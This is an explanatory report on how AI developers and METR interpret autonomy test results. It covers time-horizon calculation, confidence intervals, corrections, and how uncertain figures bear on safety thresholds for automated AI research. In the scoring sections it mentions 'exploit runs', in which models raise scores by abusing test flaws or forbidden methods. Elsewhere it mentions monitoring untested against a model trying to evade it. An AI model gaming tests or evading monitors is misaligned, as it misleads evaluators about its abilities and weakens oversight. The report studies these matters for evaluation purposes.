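# How AI developers and outside evaluators read the same autonomy test results differently

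## What evidence do developers and outside evaluators share, and where can their readings part?

An autonomy evaluation tests how well an AI system completes long, multi-step tasks without human help. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, run these tests on their own systems, as do a few outside bodies. The best known of these is METR, a nonprofit research organisation. The two sides often work from the same results, or nearly the same, but reach different conclusions about how capable a model is or how much danger it poses. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the models the company had in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning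 threshold.

A typical task gives the model a computer, written instructions and a goal that a program can check at the end. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 such tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. One, which takes a skilled person about nine minutes, is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes about eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

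METR summarizes the results as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR estimates it would complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. It describes how hard the work is, not how long the model can run unattended. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

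### Why evaluators watch AI research

METR's early example protocol for evaluators (METR, 2024) was aimed broadly at systems that could carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish on their own. Much of the attention has since moved to one kind of work, the research that improves AI itself. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "AI R&D automation" to cover any use of AI that speeds up this research.

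The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems do a large share of AI research, better systems arrive sooner, and those systems speed up the research again. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of progress, at today's rate, within months. A company advancing that fast could also develop systems with other dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology, before anyone had prepared for them. Developers therefore treat research automation as an indicator of risk, even though writing better training code harms nobody directly. The experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about how likely such runaway acceleration is, but they reported that frontier companies already use AI to speed up their research and often use new models internally before the public sees them.

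### Who publishes conclusions

Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini) are the developers that appear most in the record. Their written safety policies are, respectively, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. Each policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or reporting once a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A company's conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold is a rule-out verdict.

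Developers publish these verdicts in two kinds of document. A system card (Google calls its version a model card) accompanies a particular model and gives test results and the developer's judgement of the model's risks. In a risk report, the developer looks across its models and argues for an overall level of risk. Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, covered February to July and ran to 186 pages, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report assessed four kinds of threat, including automated research, and rated none of them above "low".

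Of the outside evaluators, METR comes closest to repeating the developers' own work. It runs tests, reviews the developers' arguments and publishes its conclusions. METR takes no payment for this, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it free access to their models. It lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with a developer, and the other three, done without any company's involvement, cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models, in some cases before release. Epoch AI, a research group, mostly collects and analyses benchmark results and leaves others to judge whether a model has crossed a company's threshold.

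### How the evidence comes to be shared

Sometimes an outsider tests the developer's model before release. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without its usual guardrails, access to the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). In such cases METR often relies heavily on information from the developer. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, summarised for Anthropic's system card (METR, 2026), rested primarily on background trends and on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR added a small number of its own tests over ten working days. When developer and evaluator agree in a case like this, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer supplied most of the numbers both relied on.

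An outsider may also review the developer's written case. In a 2025 pilot, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and saw the internal evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Claude Opus 4 did not surpass the company's autonomy threshold. Reviewers' access varies widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's review of the same report's automated research section, two weeks later, drew on extensive non-public data.

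Some exercises mix testing and review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a single pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them.

The last way to share evidence needs no cooperation, because both parties can cite the same published measurement. METR's time horizons are used this way more than any other figure. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes them directly from METR's analysis, and developers, forecasters and journalists quote them too. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic keeps an internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR reported that internal measurement when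 it studied the speed of Anthropic's research.

### From runs to a risk level

Evaluators take four steps to get from a model's attempts at a set of tasks to a conclusion such as "the risk is low." They turn the attempts into a score, the score into a claim about the model's ability, that claim into a judgment about whether the model has reached a threshold, and that judgment into a level of risk.

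Much of the scoring is mechanical. METR launches six independent runs of every task, about a thousand in all, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. But evaluators also have to make choices. They pick the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act step by step, and limit how much text the model may produce. They also have to find exploit runs, in which a model raises its score by abusing a flaw in the test or using a forbidden method. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide how to score them.

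Suppose a model attempts 40 programming tasks, each of which takes a skilled person about a day, and solves 24. The developer and an outside evaluator both accept the score of 60 percent.

They may still disagree about the model's ability. The developer points out that every task came with clear instructions and an automatic check, which real projects seldom have, and concludes that the model would complete far fewer than 60 percent of a researcher's day-long jobs. The evaluator read the 16 failures and found that the model ran out of its text allowance in six of them. With a larger allowance it might have solved 30 tasks, so the evaluator treats 60 percent as a minimum.

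Suppose the developer and the evaluator agree that the model can do well-defined jobs that take a day but loses direction in projects that last weeks. The company's policy sets a threshold at "the work of a junior researcher". The developer thinks that work includes deciding what to try next, so the model falls short. The evaluator thinks junior researchers mostly do well-defined jobs assigned by someone senior, so the model may already meet the threshold.

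Finally, the two may disagree about the risk even if they agree that the model is below the threshold. The developer might rate the risk as very low because staff monitor the model and can switch it off. The evaluator might rate it no lower than "moderate" because nobody has tested the monitoring against a model that tries to evade it, and a stronger model is due in three months. Another hundred tasks of the same kind would do little to settle any of these disputes.

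Evaluators do not always go through the steps in order. By June 2026 the tests were often saturated, meaning that a model solved so much of a test that the test could no longer place an upper limit on its ability. METR (2026) could not set such a limit when it tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but it still concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It reasoned that the results fitted a roughly on-trend advance, that a little extra evidence from Anthropic supported this reading, and that the model still made poor choices in an open-ended research task. Similarly, METR did not regard any of its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, and it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. An outside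 evaluator can therefore make its own judgement while getting much of its evidence from the developer.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are over the measurement itself. From the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted exploit runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The choice of statistical method can also change the estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve than METR's, and the new estimates better predicted results left out of the calculation. These disputes are the easiest to resolve, since the parties can share data, run more tasks or compare methods.

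In other disputes, both parties accept the figure but disagree about what it shows. One takes it as a sign that a model could soon replace researchers, while the other sees a strong performance on neat, checkable exercises. In a January note on the horizon's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors warned that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some jobs need a success rate of 98 percent or more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the wider point that benchmark scores may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

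Some evidence supports the cautious reading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies with time horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because this compares a projection with a different kind of measurement, it is weak evidence that METR's tests are wrong, but it does suggest that test results are a poor guide to performance in messy everyday work. METR has started to test for that with longer, more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task required models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs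 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Weak performance in open-ended work does not rule out that AI is already speeding up research a good deal. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined, including METR's horizons. Access to more evidence does not always settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw a large amount of private evidence, but that much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to read it.

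In the remaining kind of dispute, both parties accept a conclusion but disagree about whether the evidence is enough to support it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research as "very low". METR (2026) agreed with that rating, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

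This last kind of disagreement is about the standard of proof, not the degree of danger. In February's case, neither party's final rating was more lenient than the other's, meaning that neither put the model further below a threshold, or its risk lower, on the same evidence. They disagreed about how much proof was needed, and no accepted standard exists. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity described the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent". She wrote that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

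## How is a time horizon calculated, and what does its confidence interval leave out?

People usually cite a METR time horizon as a single number of hours, sometimes with a range. METR gets the number by fitting a fairly simple curve to pass-or-fail results. The range is a 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how much the number might have changed if METR had happened to pick other tasks. It leaves out several other sources of error, some of which could cut the figure by a third or more for the strongest models.

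### Tasks and human times

METR starts from about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of one to twenty similar tasks. The tasks in the crossword family, for example, are to build crosswords of different sizes. Most of the tasks (157) come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Another 66 are single steps that take a person under a minute, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password from a list of four. The remaining five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours.

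METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled human takes to complete it. Its contractors, who average about five years of relevant experience, get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of two and eight hours, that gives four hours (the square root of two times eight), while an ordinary average would give five. About four people try a typical task, according to Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen, but for 29 percent of tasks METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. Estimates are most common among the long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times, as METR (2026) reported when it introduced this version of the suite.

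Contractors lack the background a regular employee would have, so they work more slowly. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on some of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, while someone who already knew the project might need less than half an hour.

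### The curve

METR has the model attempt each task several times, usually six to eight, and marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. (Some tasks give partial scores, and for those METR sets a pass mark.) It then assumes that the model's chance of passing falls smoothly as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 note on its own method, METR writes this as:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

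Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task. METR has to estimate the other two numbers, *h* and *β*, for the model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

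METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of sixteen, each task counts a quarter as much as a task with no siblings, so the whole family counts as much as four such tasks instead of sixteen. Without this weighting, a few large families of near-duplicates would strongly affect the result. METR fits each model separately, so one model's results don't affect another's horizon.

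The 80% horizon needs no further data. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives:

$$t_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, because a quarter raised to the power of 1/0.6 is about 0.1. The model has a 50% chance of finishing a job that takes a person 12 hours, but it reaches 80% only on jobs about a tenth as long. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be 3 hours. The 12-hour horizon and 0.6 slope are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured when it wrote the March note.

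Because both horizons come from the same two numbers, the 80% horizon can fall even when a model has not got worse at any task. This can happen when the model gets better at long tasks that it used to fail, which may flatten the fitted curve. METR acknowledged this in its January note on the measure's limitations, writing that a more flexible curve would be better and that the 80% figure had been "kind of an afterthought".

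The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, most of which the model either passes or fails consistently. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The model passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and Nguyen found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated attempts were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task would agree about 60 percent of the time, but they agreed 83 percent of the time. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, so METR can't make up for a shortage of tasks by repeating the ones it has.

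### How METR gets the interval

METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which simulates new tests by resampling the existing one. The computer draws task families at random from METR's list, with repeats allowed, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family the same way, then attempts within each task. It then recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many rounds, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the recorded horizons.

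This procedure accounts for chance in which tasks ended up in the suite and in how the model's attempts went. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results, and estimates that this uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

For the strongest models, the range is much wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a bootstrap sample leaves out most of the tasks the model fails, little data remains to show where the curve drops below 50%, and the estimated horizon rises sharply. This is why the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

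Adding more long tasks helps narrow the confidence interval. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. How a wide interval should affect a judgement about safety is a separate dispute.

Every round of the bootstrap uses the same formula, the same human times, and METR's earlier decision on whether to count an exploit run as a pass or a failure. If any of these is wrong, the error is the same in every round, so the interval doesn't reflect it.

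### Errors that the interval misses

METR made one such error itself. Until 3 March 2026, its software used a common statistical technique called regularisation to penalise steep slopes, and the penalty made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short. The intervals could not have revealed the error because METR applied the same penalty in every round.

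The shape of the curve is less clear-cut, since METR had to pick one and the logistic is a standard choice. But on very short tasks, a logistic curve can give a model a 99.9% chance of success, and real models sometimes fail trivial tasks. If a model passes only 90% of the tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, those failures count heavily against a steep curve, and the fit settles on a flatter one. At the other end, the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours that could pull the curve back down. As a result, the 50% horizon is too long and the 80% horizon is too short.

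In one test, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR also tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent.

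METR tested which version of the calculation predicts best by leaving out one family at a time, fitting the curve to the remaining families and checking its predictions for the missing one. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models did best on both measures of error. METR's headline figures instead use a separate slope for each model, which gives Opus 4.6 a longer horizon than the shared slope would.

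Noise in the human times has a similar effect at the top of the range. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks listed as very long probably had a timing or estimate that was too high, so a model that passes one gets credit for a longer task than it completed.

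METR tried two ways to estimate how much errors in task lengths affect time horizons. It first capped all task lengths at eight hours, which cut recent models' horizons by 10 to 15 percent. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, and METR took this as a sign that a few greatly overestimated task lengths did not explain the long horizons. It then added noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to a case with no noise. This suggested that frontier models' 50% horizons might be about 30 percent too long, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60 percent reduction. The trend behind this extrapolation is uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contained had effects on horizons that ranged from none to a 150 percent increase.

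The largest change came from leaving out the public tasks. About 15 percent of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, and a model could in principle have seen those tasks in training. Counting only the private tasks, METR finds that the 50% horizon moves by 5 to 10 percent for most models. For Claude Opus 4.6 it falls by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

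Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation, which RE-Bench tasks reward. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can greatly change a strong model's time horizon, which the bootstrap is meant to reflect. But a careful evaluator could have decided from the start to use only private tasks, and would then have published a figure nearly five hours shorter.

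For Opus 4.6, METR's alternatives compare as follows.

| Calculation | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m |
| Every attempt under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9h | over 2h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8h 20m | about 1h 35m |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7h 38m | 1h 16m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 50m |
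| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5h 20m | 1h 1m |

METR correctly points out that the results of reasonable alternative choices generally stay inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This is only limited reassurance, because that interval already has to allow for luck in the choice of tasks. Each alternative would have its own wide interval, centred on a lower figure, and the last row of the table is almost exactly at the bottom of the published range. A reader who sees only "12 hours, possibly as many as 66" would guess that the main risk is underestimating the model, but nearly all of METR's own alternatives suggest the main risk is overestimating it.

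### Corrections in the other direction

METR's March note left the problem of failed human attempts for later. METR counts only the times of people who finish a task, and in the original study, 286 of 558 human attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded. People who give up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished, so tasks may be longer than METR's figures suggest. The models that pass them would then have longer time horizons than METR reports.

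In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR's correction for noise lowers them by about as much, so it is unclear whether the published horizons of the strongest models are too long or too short once both corrections are made.

ErnestScribbler also calculated how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons. If the times for different tasks are off in random directions, the errors largely cancel, and the confidence intervals become only 14 percent wider. The errors don't cancel if METR's contractors as a group were unusually fast or slow. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a published horizon of 12 hours might correspond to anything from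 about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time, the period in which the longest measured horizon doubles, changed by less than 10 percent in every version that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that doubled every human time would roughly double every model's horizon, so the time between doublings would stay the same. This doesn't hold if the error grows with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to its stronger contractors, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

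The 80% horizon is even less certain, because experts who have worked on the same data disagree about whether it is too high or too low. METR's alternative curves mostly raise it, but Jonas Moss argued in February 2026, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, that it is about ten times too high. He objects that METR's calculation ignores how much difficulty varies among tasks that take a person equally long. To be highly reliable across a whole set of tasks, a model must pass the hard ones too, and those lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to use the 80% horizon as the cautious measure.

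### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen dropped this assumption in October 2026. They fitted the relation between human time and AI difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that the curve never go down and that it have the same shape for all 26 systems.

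The relation found between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for an AI is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

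Replacing the straight line with a spline mainly changes the estimates for older models. The estimates that moved most are for systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of them fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, so the error from the formula was sometimes larger than the published range allowed for. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same answer, so this part of the analysis doesn't support a developer's argument that METR overrates its latest model.

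Fithian and Nguyen's model also gives each AI system an ability score that makes no reference to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons that Fithian and Nguyen had themselves recalculated. METR's chart seems to rank the systems very well by their ability on this kind of task. It is less exact as a measure of hours of human work, because the conversion from ability to hours depends on the flat stretch and on whatever the relation looks like beyond the end of the data.

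The time humans need for a task is a good guide to its difficulty for AI across METR's software tasks as a whole, but it can be a poor guide for other kinds of tasks. Fithian and Nguyen cite METR's attempt to repeat the analysis with video-understanding tasks, where human time had little connection with AI success.

### How the suite has changed

The first version, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026, has 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to exploit. The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The new version's confidence intervals are tighter partly because of tasks whose lengths METR had to estimate, and the bootstrap treats those estimates as exact.

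METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source system developed by the UK AI Security Institute. Two of the five models it compared on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly better on Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons on both systems. METR concluded that the move explained only a small part of the changes.

Some of those changes were large. GPT-5's horizon rose 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent. Because older models moved down and newer ones up, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time measured from 2023 onwards fell from 165 days to 131. This shift is larger than any ErnestScribbler produced by altering the human times, which suggests that the doubling time is less sensitive to errors in timing people than to a change of tasks.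 METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, as one would expect when tasks are added without strict selection rules. Horizons from the first version and from Time Horizon 1.1 are therefore not directly comparable.

By early March, Cotra was already describing the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The notice appeared at the same time as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

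A replacement is hard to build because very long tasks are expensive to time, since a single attempt may take a contractor weeks, and because it is unclear what counts as one long task. METR doesn't accept a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Cotra suspects that many real projects are also easier to divide than they appear. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can speed up a month-long software project, and most projects that take years consist of smaller jobs. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make steady progress on far larger ones, with some copies managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly may itself take two months. A colleague proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

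Fithian and Nguyen object to going further on statistical grounds. The suite gives no information about tasks beyond 30 hours, and there is no reason to expect the nearly straight relation between human time and AI difficulty to continue there. The relation might flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, so that small gains in ability would produce large jumps in the horizon, or it might steepen, so that real gains would barely raise it. Checking METR's current formula would not reveal either change.

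METR extended the measurement with the longer, more open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. In one open-ended task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised inflated claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

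The open-ended tasks introduce grading error that the older suite mostly avoided. A program scored the older tasks, so the same work always got the same score. METR's researchers scored the task in which models designed new evaluations, and two researchers may well disagree about whether a design is useful. Resampling task families, tasks and attempts would not capture that disagreement unless METR also had several people grade the same work.

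## How should a wide interval be read when the question is whether a model is safe?

METR's confidence interval covers only chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts, yet for the strongest models it is wide enough to support opposite conclusions. A claim that a model falls short of a capability threshold depends on the upper end of the interval, because the test may have missed some of the model's ability. The lower end matters for a claim that a model has improved, since the test may have overstated its ability. Headlines usually carry the point estimate, which supports neither kind of claim by itself.

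### One interval, three conclusions

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose a company's safety policy set a threshold at 40 hours. A journalist who looks at the point estimate would report that the model falls well short. A safety reviewer who looks at the upper end can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. An investor who wants a conservative estimate of the model's ability would use the lower end, "at least 5.3 hours".

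By a rough calculation, the reviewer's decision is close. A 95% interval leaves 2.5 percent of the bootstrap rounds above its upper end. If the rounds above 12 hours follow one half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 8 percent of all rounds land above 40 hours. A company that accepts a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model would clear Opus 4.6, but one that accepts only 2.5 percent would not. The 95% interval is a research convention with no special connection to safety.

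The right chance to accept depends on what each mistake costs. Let *L* be the cost of going without safeguards that a model needed, *C* the cost of safeguards that it didn't need, and *p* the chance that it has crossed the threshold. Safeguards are worth having when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

Suppose there is an 8 percent chance that a model needs safeguards. If leaving out needed safeguards would be 20 times as bad as adding unneeded ones, the company should add them once the chance passes about 5 percent, so 8 percent is enough. If it would be only five times as bad, the threshold is about 17 percent and the company can do without them. A developer and an outside evaluator may therefore agree on every run and on the interval but still reach different verdicts, since the developer pays for unneeded safeguards, while much of the harm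 from missing ones would fall on other people.

The 8 percent is shaky because the suite's longest tasks take about 30 hours. METR acknowledges in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the data do little to constrain the fitted curve beyond that length. A careful reviewer would conclude that the suite did not establish an upper limit for Opus 4.6, and would look elsewhere for evidence about 40 hours.

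The policy must also specify who bears the burden of proof. If a company must treat a model as dangerous until the upper end of the interval falls below the threshold, an imprecise test counts against the company, which then has a reason to pay for a better one. If it may treat the model as safe until the lower end rises above the threshold, an imprecise test works in its favour. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the test can't settle whether the model has crossed any threshold in that range. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR measured from 2023 onwards, models take nearly 16 months to cover that range, so the date when a model counts as crossing a threshold could differ by more than a year between the two rules.

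### The choice between 50% and 80%

The success rate can also change the verdict. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* reproduces these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026. METR has slightly revised some of them since first publication, including the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
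| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes | 21 to 105 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes | 27 to 170 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.9 to 11.6 hours | 90 minutes | 52 to 159 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.6 to 6.7 hours |

At an 80% success rate, even the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is under three hours, about a fourteenth of the invented 40-hour threshold. A company whose policy said "40 hours" without a success rate could easily clear the model at 80% and fail to clear it at 50%. The choice of success rate also changes which model looks stronger, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has about half the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon.

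Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon is the better measure depends on the danger in question. The 80% horizon suits an AI system that replaces researchers, because people must check and repair its work if it is unreliable. In its November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR argued that speeding up AI research more than tenfold would require near-complete automation with very little human review, which an agent that fails a fifth of day-long tasks could hardly provide. But an AI system that can try many times and needs to succeed only once, for example at breaking into a computer, is dangerous at a much lower success rate. For such threats, even the 50% horizon may understate the problem.

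### How METR treated the upper end

In the same assessment, METR based its conclusion on the upper end of its projections. It estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected OpenAI's trend six months ahead and took the 97.5th percentile, 13 hours 25 minutes. It expected most other reasonable projections to stay below 20 hours, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose a catastrophic risk through automated research.

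METR also checked whether its suite could have registered a much higher score. It built an imaginary "composite" agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered flawed. METR noted that this method exaggerates what is achievable because it picks the luckiest agent on every task. Still, the check showed that the suite could measure a longer horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, so the upper end of the model's interval reflected real failures and METR could reasonably rely on it.

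A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end was about twice the composite's horizon, but this time METR gave it little weight. It said the suite had too few long tasks to bound the model's horizon with confidence, but that it would be surprised if further investigation showed a horizon above 20 hours. It based this on its experience of working with the model and on the model's results on particular tasks (some outside the suite) and other benchmarks.

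If an evaluator may drop an upper end that seems implausible, a developer may too, and the developer has more to gain. METR's decision is defensible because it relied on evidence from outside the test and amounted to a prediction that a better test could refute. Six weeks later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) provided that test, with more than twice as many long tasks. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. METR later corrected its software, which lowered the upper end to 10.4 hours.

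The point estimate barely changed, going from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 4.9 hours. But the change in the interval is decisive for a policy with a 15-hour threshold, because METR's December interval extended past 15 hours and its current one does not. The support for METR's judgement is limited, though, because the two suites share most of their tasks and the lengths of most long tasks in the new one are estimates.

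METR's staff warned the public about the whole estimate for Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Lee also explains that as benchmarks that report a percentage saturate, their scores bunch together near the maximum and the models look alike, whereas METR's interval widens.

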